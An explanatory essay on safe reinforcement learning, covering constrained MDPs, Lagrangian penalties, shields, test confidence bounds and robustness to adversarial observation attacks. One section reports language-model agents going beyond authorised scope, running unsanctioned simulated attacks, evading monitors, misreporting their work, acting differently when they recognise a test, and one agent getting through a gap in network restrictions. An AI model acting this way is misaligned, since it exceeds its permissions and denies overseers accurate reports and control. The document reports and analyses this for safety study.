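# Robustness, constraint satisfaction and explainability in safe reinforcement learning: whether one implies another

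## Reinforcement learning agents and the three properties asked of them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make decisions by trying actions and scoring the results. It suits problems where people can easily state the goal but can't spell out how to reach it. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024), in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of chess, where everyone knows what counts as winning but nobody can write down the right move for every position. Engineers have applied the method to transport, manufacturing and healthcare, among other fields. People who want such a program to control a physical machine usually need it to stay within safety limits, keep working when something disturbs its sensors or surroundings, and act in ways they can understand. Each of these properties has its own research literature, definitions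 and tests, and it is not obvious that a program with one of them will have either of the others.

### Agents, policies and Markov decision processes

In reinforcement learning, the agent is the learner and the environment is everything it acts on. At each step, the agent receives an observation, takes an action and gets back a reward, a number that scores the result. For example, a delivery robot carrying parcels across a building might observe a number for how crowded a short corridor is, then choose between that corridor and a longer one. The policy is the rule that turns an observation into an action. The robot's policy could be to take the short corridor when crowding is below some level. In deep reinforcement learning, which accounts for most current work, the policy is a neural network. A policy may also involve chance, giving a probability for each action.

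The standard mathematical model of all this is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has six parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state from the current state and action, a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The word "Markov" marks one assumption, that the next state depends on the current state and action and on nothing earlier. If the agent follows policy π and collects rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, the value of the policy is

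V_r(π) = the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

and ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy that makes this as large as possible.

The basic model assumes that the agent has access to the true state, which real sensors rarely provide. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents built on large language models, uses the usual extension, the partially observable MDP, which adds a function giving the probability of each observation in each state. The delivery robot, for example, acts on the crowding that its sensor reports, but the bumps depend on the actual crowding, so a sensor that reads low will send the robot into a fuller corridor than the policy's designer allowed for.

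### Cost, budget and the best permitted policy

So far nothing stops the robot from running into people. One remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward for every bump, but then someone has to choose the size of the penalty, and a penalty doesn't translate in any obvious way into a number of bumps. Safe reinforcement learning usually keeps two accounts instead. Unsafe events incur a cost, which is separate from reward. V_c(π) is the total cost that policy π incurs on average, and the budget κ is the most that the designer will accept. The resulting model is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), and its objective is

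maximise V_r(π) over all policies π, subject to V_c(π) ≤ κ.

Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025) base their whole account of the field on this model in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*. Some versions of the model discount later costs, and some limit the cost at every step, or the chance of a high total, rather than the average.

In a numerical version of the robot example, crowding x is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Taking the short corridor earns the robot a reward of 10 and causes a bump with probability x. Taking the long corridor earns 6 and never causes a bump. The budget is 0.08 expected bumps per delivery, or about eight in a hundred deliveries.

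The short route earns 4 more than the long one at any level of crowding x, but its risk grows with x. If a policy took the short route at x = 0.6 and the long one at x = 0.2, swapping the two would cut the cost without changing the reward. The best policy therefore takes the short route only when x is below some threshold t. The robot then takes the short route with probability t, so its expected reward is 10t + 6(1 − t) = 6 + 4t. Its expected cost is the integral of x from 0 to t, which is t²/2. Reward rises with t, so the designer raises t until the expected cost reaches the budget of 0.08. Setting t²/2 = 0.08 gives t = 0.4 and an expected reward of 7.6.

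| Policy | Expected reward | Expected bumps |
|---|---|---|
| Always long | 6 | 0 |
| Short 16% of the time, whatever the sensor reads | 6.64 | 0.08 |
| Short when x is below 0.4 | 7.6 | 0.08 |
| Short when x is below 0.8 | 9.2 | 0.32 |
| Always short | 10 | 0.5 |

The second and third rows have the same cost but differ in reward by 0.96. This difference is the value of the sensor, and the policy gains it only by relying on the sensor's reading.

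*Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) calls the policies in the last two rows "tempting", meaning that they earn more reward than the best policy within the budget but exceed the budget. If no such policies existed, a designer could maximise reward, ignore cost and still get a safe policy. When they do exist, pursuing more reward pushes the policy over the budget, so the training method has to hold it back.

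The most common way to hold the agent back is to penalise cost with a weight λ. Lagrangian methods maximise V_r + λ(κ − V_c), raising λ while V_c is above the limit κ and lowering it when V_c is below. For the robot, the short route gains 4 and carries an expected penalty of λx, so the robot takes it whenever x is below 4/λ. A penalty of 10 per bump gives the right threshold, 0.4. A penalty of 5 gives a threshold of 0.8 and four times the permitted number of bumps. Xu and colleagues warn that constraint satisfaction is sensitive to a hand-picked λ, and this example shows that sensitivity even in a problem with one decision.

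The budget also guarantees little about any single trip. At x = 0.39, the best permitted policy sends the robot down the short corridor with a 39% chance of a bump.

### Training and deployment

During training, an agent tries actions and a learning algorithm adjusts its policy. In deployment, the agent follows this policy, usually without further changes. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (Shao, 2025) names driving, lending and medical treatment as areas where learning by trial and error in the real environment is costly, dangerous or impossible.

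A limit on cost can therefore apply to either stage. In safe deployment, only the finished policy has to stay within the budget. Safe exploration is much stricter, because every intermediate policy has to stay within it too. If the delivery robot chose its corridor by tossing a coin while it gathered data, it would cause a quarter of a bump per delivery on average, or 250 bumps in a thousand practice runs, and the final policy might still be the one with t = 0.4. Xu and colleagues take safe deployment as their default and note that the stricter version has been studied less. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez add that no method can rule out bad outcomes during exploration without some prior knowledge of the environment. This seems right, because a robot that knows nothing about corridors would have to risk bumps to learn about them.

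The usual ways around the problem are to learn from records of past decisions or to train in a simulator, where a crash does no harm. Shao points out that a policy learned from records becomes unreliable once it leads the agent into situations the records don't cover. Simulators differ from the real world, and this "sim-to-real gap" can make an agent fail or behave unpredictably outside the simulator. Either way, the agent seldom works in exactly its nominal conditions, meaning the undisturbed environment and sensors with which it trained or first passed its tests.

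The same gap limits what the research can show, because most experiments use simulated control tasks. Xu and colleagues make three complaints about such benchmarks. Results on simple tasks may not carry over to complex real ones. Most benchmarks use tasks and settings that their creators fixed in advance, which limits variety and may build in the creators' biases. And benchmarks that draw their test cases at random rarely include catastrophic events, so they understate the risk. A clean record in simulation is some evidence about a deployed robot's safety, but it is weakest for the rare accidents that matter most to a deployer.

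### What deployers ask for, and why they want all of it

A policy satisfies its constraint if its expected cost stays within the budget. It is robust if it still performs nearly as well, or still keeps its limits, under every disturbance in a stated set, such as all sensor readings within 0.1 of the true value. It is explainable if a person can find out what it does and why, either by reading the policy itself or from an account that a separate method produces.

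The case for constraints is the most direct. Wei, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Trustworthy AI* (2026), writes that failures in driving, robotics and healthcare can cause physical harm, economic loss and loss of trust. Agents need robustness because normal operating conditions don't last. Xu and colleagues use the example of a self-driving car. An attacker may tamper with its camera, laser range sensor or actuators, and the weather and the city will change even without an attacker. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues for explainability because neural networks are opaque, and gives three uses for an explanation: trust, compliance with rules, and debugging.

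Testing a robot and reading its rules reveal different mistakes, so a deployer who settles for one or two of the three properties may miss some. Suppose a hospital buys the delivery robot. A test of the constraint finds 0.08 bumps per delivery, a figure that holds for the conditions of the test. A robustness test widens those conditions to the disturbances that somebody thought to include. A person who can read the rule "short corridor below 0.4" can spot something that neither test covered, for instance that the rule doesn't account for whether the people in the corridor are on crutches. But reading the rule won't show how often the sensor is wrong. These differences are probably why the three demands tend to appear together. *Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems* (2025) lists safety constraints, the sim-to-real gap and the interpretability of learned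 behaviour among the obstacles to using reinforcement learning in physical systems.

### How surveys group the properties

Surveys of the field disagree on which properties belong together. Xu and colleagues group robustness, safety and generalizability (doing well in environments that the agent did not meet in training) as "intrinsic" properties. They leave explainability to their outlook section, among "extrinsic" matters such as privacy, ethics and fairness, because they stay within the MDP and take human preferences as given. This division is defensible, since one can write robustness and safety as conditions on V_r and V_c without referring to a person, whereas an explanation has to be an explanation to someone. Xu and colleagues also doubt that anyone can yet give a fully quantitative and verifiable explanation of an agent in a changing, uncertain environment.

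They offer explicit hypotheses about how these properties relate. They expect each property to reduce reward somewhat, since a safe agent keeps away from risky but profitable regions and training for robustness can smooth a policy too much. The robot's budget, for example, reduces its reward from a possible 10 to 7.6. They also think that safety, robustness and generalizability overlap, and that an agent that fails under adversarial perturbation should not be called safe. In 2022 they wrote that researchers had rarely studied how to design systems that combine all of these properties with high task performance.

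The 2026 survey by Qi and colleagues covers a very different kind of agent, a language model with tools and memory, but divides the properties in nearly the same way. It groups safety and robustness into a single core dimension and includes transparency only as context. Qi and colleagues also mention that explanations misrepresenting what the system does can lead people to trust it too much.

Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez find that "robust" is used fairly consistently, and they define robust reinforcement learning as methods that cope with all the relevant sources of uncertainty. They find "safe" badly overloaded, with at least four meanings: performing consistently in varied conditions, keeping to constraints, pursuing the right objective, and accepting human intervention. Their own definition of safe reinforcement learning includes all four, and they note that it therefore covers robustness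 as well.

This breadth is harmless in a practical checklist, but it makes it impossible to test whether one property implies another. If "safe" already means "consistent in varied conditions", then safe agents are robust by definition, and no experiment could show otherwise. The definition may not even support that implication, since it asks for "reasonable system performance and/or respect [for] safety constraints", and the "or" admits a method that secures only one of them. The question is meaningful only if safety has the narrower meaning of keeping cost within budget and robustness is defined without reference to safety.

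*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Safety and Trustworthiness in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Dearstyne, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues, 2025) does give explainability its own category. It proposes SAFE-RL, a structured set of questions that developers of small drones and similar machines answer with evidence. The framework takes the three dimensions of Xu and colleagues and adds transparency, defined as clarity, interpretability and auditability. Dearstyne and colleagues concede that transparency is "interwoven with safety" but separate it to emphasize the human overseer. SAFE-RL has 7 questions for robustness, 6 for generalizability, 10 for safety and 4 for transparency. These counts add up to 27, but the subgoals contain only 17 questions in total, so some must count towards more than one property.

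That double counting assumes a link between the properties that the paper doesn't test. Two of its co-authors and one outside expert each applied the questions to a system of their own, and the paper reports examples of their answers but no measurements of how the systems behaved. One question was whether the system highlights safety-critical factors for a human overseer. The two co-authors described displays of planned paths, one with the separation distances between drones and the other with confidence and risk estimates. The outside expert, who works on small ground vehicles, marked the question as not applicable because only the people who train the vehicles would oversee them in deployment.

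## Constraint satisfaction: what is promised and how it is checked

A budget of 0.08 bumps per delivery limits the average number of bumps. People who ask for a safe robot often want something stronger, for instance that it will almost never knock anybody over, or that no single trip will be dangerous. Each requirement has its own formula, and a policy can satisfy one while badly violating another.

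### Four kinds of limit

Suppose the hospital's robot makes ten deliveries in a shift. Scraping a door frame has a cost of 0.05, and knocking a person over has a cost of 5. One policy scrapes a door frame on every delivery and does nothing worse. Another incurs no cost on the first nine deliveries, but on the tenth it takes a shortcut through a crowded ward, where it has a 10% chance of knocking someone over. Both policies have an expected cost of 0.5 per shift. In the table, c₁ to c₁₀ are the costs of the ten deliveries.

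| Limit | Formula | Scraping policy | Shortcut policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| On expected total cost | V_c(π) ≤ 0.5 | 0.5: within the limit | 0.5: within the limit |
| On the probability of violation | P(robot knocks someone over during the shift) ≤ 0.01 | 0: within the limit | 0.1: over |
| On expected cost at every step | E[c_h] ≤ 0.1 for every delivery h | 0.05 each time: within the limit | 0.5 on the last delivery: over |
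| On total cost, with certainty | P(c₁ + … + c₁₀ ≤ 0.5) = 1 | always 0.5: within the limit | 5 in one shift out of ten: over |

A constraint can also require certainty at each step, so that P(c_h ≤ 0.1) = 1 for every h and the robot never passes through a state whose cost exceeds 0.1. Kushwaha and colleagues give the torque in a robot arm and the dose of a drug as examples where designers need this, because exceeding the limit even once can do irreversible damage.

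The limit on expected cost restricts bad outcomes a little. By Markov's inequality, if a cost is never negative and averages 0.5, the chance that it reaches 5 is at most 0.5/5, or 10%. The shortcut policy has exactly a 10% chance of an accident that large, the highest chance the budget allows.

Discounting loosens the limit further. If the only cost is 1 for a failure that ends the episode, the expected discounted cost is the probability of failure, with later failures counting for less. With a discount factor of 0.99, a failure at step 200 counts as only 0.134. If a designer sets the budget at 0.01, hoping for a 1% chance of failure, a policy that fails at step 200 in about 7.5% of episodes would still meet it.

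Stricter limits usually reduce reward. In the corridor problem, a robot that must be certain never to bump anyone has to take the long corridor every time and earns a reward of 6, while the best policy within the average budget earns 7.6.

### How the limits relate

In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) set out seven versions of the constraint and ask when a designer can replace one with another. Some replacements are exact. For example, a limit on the expected number of steps in unsafe states is a limit on expected total cost in which every such step has a cost of 1.

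Limits on the probability of violation are hard to optimise directly, so designers often limit the expected number of violations instead. This number is the sum of the chances of violation at each step, and the chance of at least one violation is never greater than that sum. A designer who wants at most a 1% chance of any violation can therefore train the agent to keep the expected number below 0.01. Wachi and colleagues call this a conservative approximation, because it guarantees that the original limit is met but also rules out some policies that would meet it. Suppose a robot has a 1% chance of getting stuck in an unsafe area for 100 steps and otherwise stays safe. It meets the 1% limit, but its expected number of unsafe steps is 1, which is 100 times the limit of 0.01.

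Another result turns a limit on the total into a limit at every step by tracking the remaining budget. If the robot starts a shift with 0.5 and scrapes four door frames, it has 0.3 left, and its next action must not use more than that. When the limit must hold with certainty, this gives the agent a rule it can follow as it goes, provided that some action always fits within the remaining budget. When the limit applies only to the expected total, the allowance at each step depends on how much the policy uses on average before then. The equivalence seems less useful in that case, because the designer can't write down the allowances before choosing the policy.

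### During training and after it

The type of limit also affects whether a method can guarantee safety during training. Wachi and colleagues list 18 methods that learn by interacting with the environment under a limit on expected total cost. Twelve have no safety proof, five have a proof only for the policy that training converges to, and one has a proof that also covers training. Of the eight methods with a fixed limit that must hold with certainty at every step, seven have a proof that covers training.

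A likely reason is that the learner can check a limit on each step before it acts, whereas an average is defined only over many episodes. Safe exploration requires prior knowledge, which can come from a model of the environment or from a set of states the designer already knows to be safe.

For methods that learn from recorded data, safety is harder to guarantee in the finished policy than during training. Wachi and colleagues class all five such methods that limit expected total cost as safe during training, but for three of them they list no proof that the finished policy will stay within the limit.

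### Raising a penalty until the cost falls

The Lagrangian method finds the right penalty λ by repeating three steps:

1. Train a policy to maximise the penalised reward, r − λc, for the current penalty λ.
2. Run the policy and estimate its expected cost V_c.
3. Replace λ with λ + α(V_c − κ), or with zero if the result is negative, where α is a step size that the designer chooses.

In the corridor problem, where the robot takes the short route when crowding is below 4/λ, starting from λ = 5 with α = 10 produces these policies:

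| Round | Penalty λ | Takes the short corridor below | Expected bumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 0.54 | 0.146 |
| 3 | 8.06 | 0.50 | 0.123 |
| 4 | 8.49 | 0.47 | 0.111 |
| After many rounds | 10 | 0.40 | 0.08 |

Every policy before the final one exceeds the budget, so this run would be unsuitable for a robot learning among real patients. With a larger step size, α = 50, the penalty jumps from 5 to 17 in one round, and the robot becomes so cautious that its expected reward drops to about 6.9.

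The final penalty of 10 means that, near the budget, each extra 0.01 of permitted bumps adds about 0.1 of reward. A designer who finds this gain far too large or too small has reason to reconsider the budget.

Kushwaha and colleagues describe mathematical conditions under which the best policy at the right penalty is also the best policy within the budget. Sometimes that policy has to be a mixture of others. Without a crowding sensor, for example, the robot would always take the short corridor at any penalty below 8 and always take the long one at any penalty above 8. The designer wants it to take the short corridor 16% of the time, so the penalty would keep swinging around 8, and only a mixture of the two policies would use the budget exactly.

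The guarantee also assumes that training finds the best policy in every round and that the cost estimate is exact. In practice, training a neural network produces a reasonably good policy, and the cost is estimated from a limited number of episodes. Over 100 deliveries, a robot with a true rate of 0.08 will usually record between 3 and 13 bumps, so λ may rise or fall by chance. Wachi and colleagues list no safety guarantee for PPO-Lagrangian, which combines this method with proximal policy optimization, a popular training algorithm. Other methods that adjust a penalty have proofs for the policy they converge to, but under stronger assumptions.

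### Blocking actions with a shield

A shield checks each action before the agent carries it out. It needs a model that gives the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s. From this model, it computes

risk(s, a) = the sum over all s′ of P(s′ | s, a) × m(s′),

where m(s′) is 1 if s′ is unsafe, and otherwise the smallest risk of any action available in s′. In words, the risk of an action is the chance that it leads to an unsafe state even if the agent acts as carefully as possible afterwards. The designer chooses how many steps ahead to look, and sets a threshold δ. The shield blocks every action whose risk is above δ, and the policy picks from the rest. If the shield would block everything, a common fallback is to allow the least risky action.

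Looking ahead matters because some harmless actions lead to places with no safe way out. Suppose a robot can enter a narrow passage without hurting anyone, but once it is inside, there's a 10% chance that someone steps out in front of it, whichever way it goes. A shield that looks only one step ahead computes no risk in entering, so it lets the robot in. A shield that looks two steps ahead computes a risk of 10% and, with a threshold of 5%, keeps the robot out.

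With a threshold of zero, a shield can guarantee that the agent never enters an unsafe state, even if the policy is an untrained network choosing at random. That is why shields suit training as well as deployment. The guarantee requires that:

- the model includes everything that can actually happen
- the list of unsafe states is complete
- the shield knows the true state, which a faulty sensor may hide from it
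- the calculation covers the rest of the episode
- the agent starts somewhere from which a safe course exists.

A threshold above zero on the risk of each action can still allow a high total risk. If an agent takes a 1% risk at each of 100 steps, and the risks are independent, its chance of at least one accident is 63%. A limit on each action also doesn't determine the average risk. In the corridor problem, a shield with a threshold of 0.4 produces the same policy as the Lagrangian method, and 0.08 bumps per delivery. In a busy week with crowding spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.4, the shield would allow every short trip and the robot would cause 0.35 bumps per delivery. The Lagrangian policy would cause just as many, because its threshold is also fixed after training.

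A designer can also write the rules for a shield in a formal language. Wachi and colleagues mention linear temporal logic, which can express conditions on sequences of events, such as "always return to the charger before the battery runs out". People can check rules like these more easily than a network's weights, but they still have to think of the rules themselves.

### How much a clean test shows

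Common training methods do not guarantee that a policy will satisfy its constraints, so designers mostly rely on tests. If a policy's true violation rate per episode is p, the chance that it completes N independent episodes without a violation is (1 − p)^N. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% upper confidence bound on the violation rate after N such episodes, which is approximately 3/N.

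300 clean episodes support only the claim that the violation rate is below 1%. At a 1% rate, a robot that makes 50 deliveries a day would have an accident every two days on average. A designer would need about three million clean episodes to support a claim of "below one in a million" by testing alone. A single violation in 300 episodes raises the upper limit to about 1.6%.

The formula is valid only if the designer tests one policy, chosen in advance. Suppose a team saves 20 versions of a policy during training, each with a true violation rate of 1%, tests each for 300 episodes and keeps one that had no violations. Any single version has only a 5% chance of passing, but the chance that at least one passes is 63%. The team should test the version it keeps again on new episodes, ideally ones that resemble deployment.

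Measured averages can also mislead when accidents are rare and severe. In a ten-shift test, the shortcut policy has a 35% chance of knocking nobody over. Its measured cost is then zero, while the scraping policy's is 0.5, so a tester comparing averages would choose the policy that will eventually injure someone. Testers can partly address this by reporting the average cost of the worst 5% of shifts, known as conditional value at risk. Its true value is 5 for the shortcut policy and 0.5 for the scraping policy. But the measured value for the shortcut policy stays at zero until the tester has run enough shifts to see an accident.

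Standard benchmarks mostly report averages. Ray, Achiam and Amodei released Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks, in 2019 with *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. It reports average reward per episode, average total cost per episode, and the cost rate over all of training, which includes unsafe steps the agent took while learning. The experiments allowed an average cost of 25 per 1,000-step episode, with each unsafe step costing 1. A policy with no unsafe steps in 95% of episodes and 500 in the other 5% would meet that limit exactly. Reporting the share of episodes with a cost above 25, alongside the average, would reveal this pattern.

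### Hazards that nobody charged for

All of these tests count only the events that the designer included in the cost function. If the cost function leaves out a hazard, a policy can stay within budget and record no violations while doing harm.

The constraint may even push the agent towards a hazard that the cost function leaves out. Suppose the delivery robot can also go through a fire exit, for a reward of 9. It never bumps anyone there, but it blocks the exit, and the designer forgot to include that in the cost. Without the constraint, the robot would always take the short corridor, for a reward of 10. With the budget of 0.08 bumps, its best policy is to take the short corridor when crowding is below 0.4 and the fire exit the rest of the time. The robot now blocks the exit on 60% of its deliveries, but its recorded cost is exactly 0.08, so it satisfies the constraint.

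Raising λ wouldn't help, because it multiplies the cost, and the cost function assigns zero cost to blocking the fire exit. A shield would help only if its list of unsafe states included a blocked exit. Somebody has to notice the omission, perhaps by watching the robot or reading its policy, and then correct the cost function.

### Limits stated in words

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models as agents that run programs and use websites on a person's behalf. These agents' limits usually come as instructions, such as to work only on the systems named in the task. Nobody has a cost function for "stay within your authorised scope", so a person or another model has to judge whether each action broke the rule.

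OpenAI tested this for GPT-6 Astra, which it began releasing in September 2026. It gave models difficult or impossible tasks to see whether they would go outside the permitted target. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra did so 0% of the time. By the 3/N formula, zero violations in 100 runs would still leave a true rate of up to 3% plausible.

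A test by the UK's AI Security Institute ranked the same two models in the opposite order. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that Astra carried out unsanctioned simulated attacks on the software supply chain in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. Some of these attacks occurred even though the instructions ruled out anything not listed as in scope. The institute ran the tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and noted that the model may have behaved differently because it recognised a simulation. The two results are hard to combine into a single violation rate because each describes a different set of tasks, and a deployer would need to know which set is closer to the work the agent will do.

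An alternative is to count violations during ordinary work, but a person or a monitor has to detect them. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. It also reports that Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when testers told it to attempt sabotage. A lower number of flags is better evidence of good behaviour if the monitor is equally good at catching both models.

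On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". In some tests the model also misreported what it had done, so its own reports are a poor record of violations.

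The decision involved a trade-off similar to the one between reward and cost. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* describes a model that had become less likely to abandon unfinished tasks, but could continue without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools when that was unsafe. Jain said it remains difficult to balance persistence against staying in scope. A constrained Markov decision process would set that balance with a budget, but someone would have to decide how many unauthorised actions are acceptable and how to count them.

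OpenAI released a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had also cut off its most capable systems' internet access before resuming their training after a pause. Cutting off access works like a very crude shield, removing a whole class of actions without estimating the risk of each one. It works only if the block has no gaps, and a gap in OpenAI's earlier network restrictions had let an agent through in September.

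The new model may also be harder to test. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's findings that the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work and showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. If a model keeps to its limits more carefully when it recognises a test, it will break them more often in real use than a clean test record suggests, however many runs are tested.

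## Robustness: what is disturbed and what must stay the same

Anyone who calls a policy robust has to say what may change, by how much, and what has to stay the same. A delivery robot might cope with a noisy sensor but not with a slippery floor. With the noisy sensor, it might also keep earning its usual reward while bumping into more people.

### What can be disturbed

A disturbance can affect any part of the Markov decision process. Xu and colleagues sort robust methods by whether they guard against errors in the observations the agent receives, the actions it carries out, or the transition and reward functions. The table shows how such disturbances affect the robot that takes the short corridor when its sensor reads below 0.4.

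| What changes | Example | Expected reward | Expected bumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nominal conditions | 7.6 | 0.08 |
| Observation | Sensor reads 0.1 too high | 7.2 | 0.045 |
| Observation | Sensor reads 0.1 too low | 8.0 | 0.125 |
| Action | One trip in ten goes down the wrong corridor | 7.68 | 0.114 |
| Dynamics | People walk faster, so bumps are 50% more likely | 7.6 | 0.12 |
| Task | A slow door cuts the short corridor's reward to 5 | 5.6 | 0.08 |

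In three of these cases, the robot exceeds its budget of 0.08 bumps without losing any reward, so measuring only reward would not reveal the violation.

The pattern of the errors matters as well as their size. If the sensor's error is random, with every value between −0.1 and 0.1 equally likely, the robot causes about 0.082 bumps per delivery. An adversary who chooses each error within the same limits can raise that to 0.125. Researchers often assume an adversary even when nobody is likely to attack, because a policy that copes with the worst error in a range also copes with the others.

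*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) offers over 60 simulated tasks in which a tester can choose what to disturb and how. Gu and colleagues used proximal policy optimization to train a simulated four-legged robot, then had a language model choose changes to its observations. The robot lost more reward than it did under uniform random noise in the same range. With random noise on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, reward fell fastest when the agent had trained without it. Methods designed for robustness also had trouble, and one lost a good deal of reward when Gu and colleagues varied gravity and wind, or the length of a robot's torso and foot.

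### What has to stay the same

Much of the research on robustness concerns disturbed observations. The usual perturbation set is the ε-ball around the true observation s:

B_ε(s) = all observations s̃ in which every number is within ε of the corresponding number in s.

With ε = 0.1 and true crowding of 0.3, for example, the robot's sensor may report anything from 0.2 to 0.4. An attacker follows some rule h that replaces each s with an observation h(s) from this set. The agent acts on h(s), while the true state still determines the reward, the cost and what happens next. If π_h is the policy π under this attack, a designer can ask for any of the following:

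- **The same action:** π(s̃) = π(s) for every s̃ in B_ε(s).
- **Little lost reward:** V_r(π) − min V_r(π_h) ≤ Δ, where the minimum is over all attacks h. A policy that meets this condition is reward-robust.
- **Cost within budget:** max V_c(π_h) ≤ κ, where the maximum is over all attacks h. A policy that meets this condition is constraint-robust.

*A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) uses the condition on reward and sets Δ as a fraction of the undisturbed reward. If the hospital tolerates a 10% loss, its robot is reward-robust for ε = 0.1, since the worst attack reduces its reward from 7.6 to 7.2. It isn't constraint-robust, since another attack raises its cost to 0.125. To keep the cost within budget under every attack, the designer has to lower the threshold from 0.4 to 0.3, which reduces the undisturbed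 reward to 7.2.

The robot keeps the same action under every permitted error unless crowding is between 0.3 and 0.5. Requiring this at every level of crowding would force the robot to ignore its sensor. Steps no larger than the permitted error can lead from a reading of 0 to a reading of 1, so if no such step may change the action, the action must be the same for every reading.

A policy that ignores its sensor is perfectly robust to sensor errors. The robot that takes the short corridor 16% of the time, whatever the sensor reads, loses no reward under any attack and always stays within budget. But it earns only 6.64, which is less than the threshold policy earns at its worst. A small loss under attack is therefore only useful if the policy earns a high reward without the attack.

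### How researchers found the problem

Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) showed in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* that tiny changes to the screen could mislead policies that play Atari games. They trained policies for four games with three algorithms, then attacked them with the fast gradient sign method. This method calculates whether brightening or darkening each pixel would make the policy's preferred action less likely, then changes every pixel by ε in that direction. The input contained 28,224 numbers (four frames of 84 by 84 pixels), so many tiny changes could add up to a large one.

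In many cases, a change of 0.001 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1 cut the score by half or more. Saving the screen as an ordinary 8-bit image would erase a change this small, so an attacker would need access to the numbers inside the system, which is a lot to assume. However, Huang and colleagues found that an attacker didn't need access to the policy itself. An attacker could train another policy for the same game, calculate the changes that misled it, and use those against the target, with a somewhat smaller effect.

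Later attacks exploited the fact that an agent acts over time. *ARB4WM* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn a model of their environment, describes attacks that alter only selected frames but disrupt the agent's behaviour over a long period. Xu and colleagues describe an attacker who controls only the agent's opponent in a game, not the agent's sensors, and trains that opponent to move in ways that make the agent fail.

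### Training against disturbances

In adversarial training, the agent practises against an attacker:

1. Run the current policy in a simulator while an attacker changes each observation within the ε-ball.
2. Update the attacker so that the agent earns less.
3. Update the policy so that it earns more under attack.
4. Repeat until neither improves much.

The attacker's strength is hard to set. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that too strong an attack can make the task effectively unsolvable, so the agent learns nothing, while too weak an attack produces little robustness. When an attacker can change the observations, there may also be no policy that is best from every starting state, according to a proof cited in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025). An ordinary Markov decision process does have such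 a policy.

Smoothness regularisation avoids the extra practice runs. It penalises a policy for responding differently to similar observations:

1. For each observation s from an ordinary training run, calculate limits on the action probabilities that the network could give anywhere in B_ε(s).
2. From these limits, estimate D(s), the largest change in the action probabilities. It is 0 if they can't change and 1 if the policy can switch completely from one action to another.
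3. Add λ times the average of D(s) to the quantity that training minimises.

Andam and colleagues prove that the reward lost to the worst attack is at most 2R/(1 − γ)² times the average D, where R is the largest possible absolute reward at one step. This bound explains why smoothing helps, but its value is rarely useful. With γ = 0.99, an average D of 0.01 gives a bound of 200R, which is already the largest possible difference in reward between any two policies.

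The penalty also treats all changes of action alike, whether or not they matter. Suppose the robot's probability of taking the short corridor falls gradually from 1 at a reading of 0.2 to 0 at 0.6, instead of dropping all at once at 0.4. The average D for ε = 0.1 falls from 0.2 to 0.125. But a sensor that reads 0.1 too high still lowers the reward by 0.4, and even with a perfect sensor the robot now causes 0.087 bumps, which is over budget.

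Andam and colleagues propose choosing λ automatically. The designer sets the largest acceptable loss of reward, and the Lagrangian method adjusts λ, using lost reward where it would normally use cost. Of the three tolerances they tried, 20% gave the most consistent results, and the strictest, 10%, sometimes produced a much less robust policy.

### What attack tests can and can't show

Andam and colleagues tested each method against 2,328 attackers from three families that learn to attack a particular policy. Earlier studies used between 30 and 216. The table gives average reward per episode for some of their agents on HalfCheetah and Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker.

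| Task and training method | No attack | Robust SARSA | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, WocaR-RL | 5,666 | 401 | −89 | 51 |
| HalfCheetah, Radial | 4,054 | 4,028 | 4,037 | 4,033 |
| HalfCheetah, smoothness with automatic λ | 4,983 | 4,802 | 4,818 | 4,831 |
| Walker2d, smoothness with fixed λ | 6,129 | 803 | 401 | 591 |
| Walker2d, smoothness with automatic λ | 5,763 | 4,858 | 3,866 | 4,338 |
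| Walker2d, worst case must keep improving | 4,434 | 2,667 | 3,108 | 1,603 |

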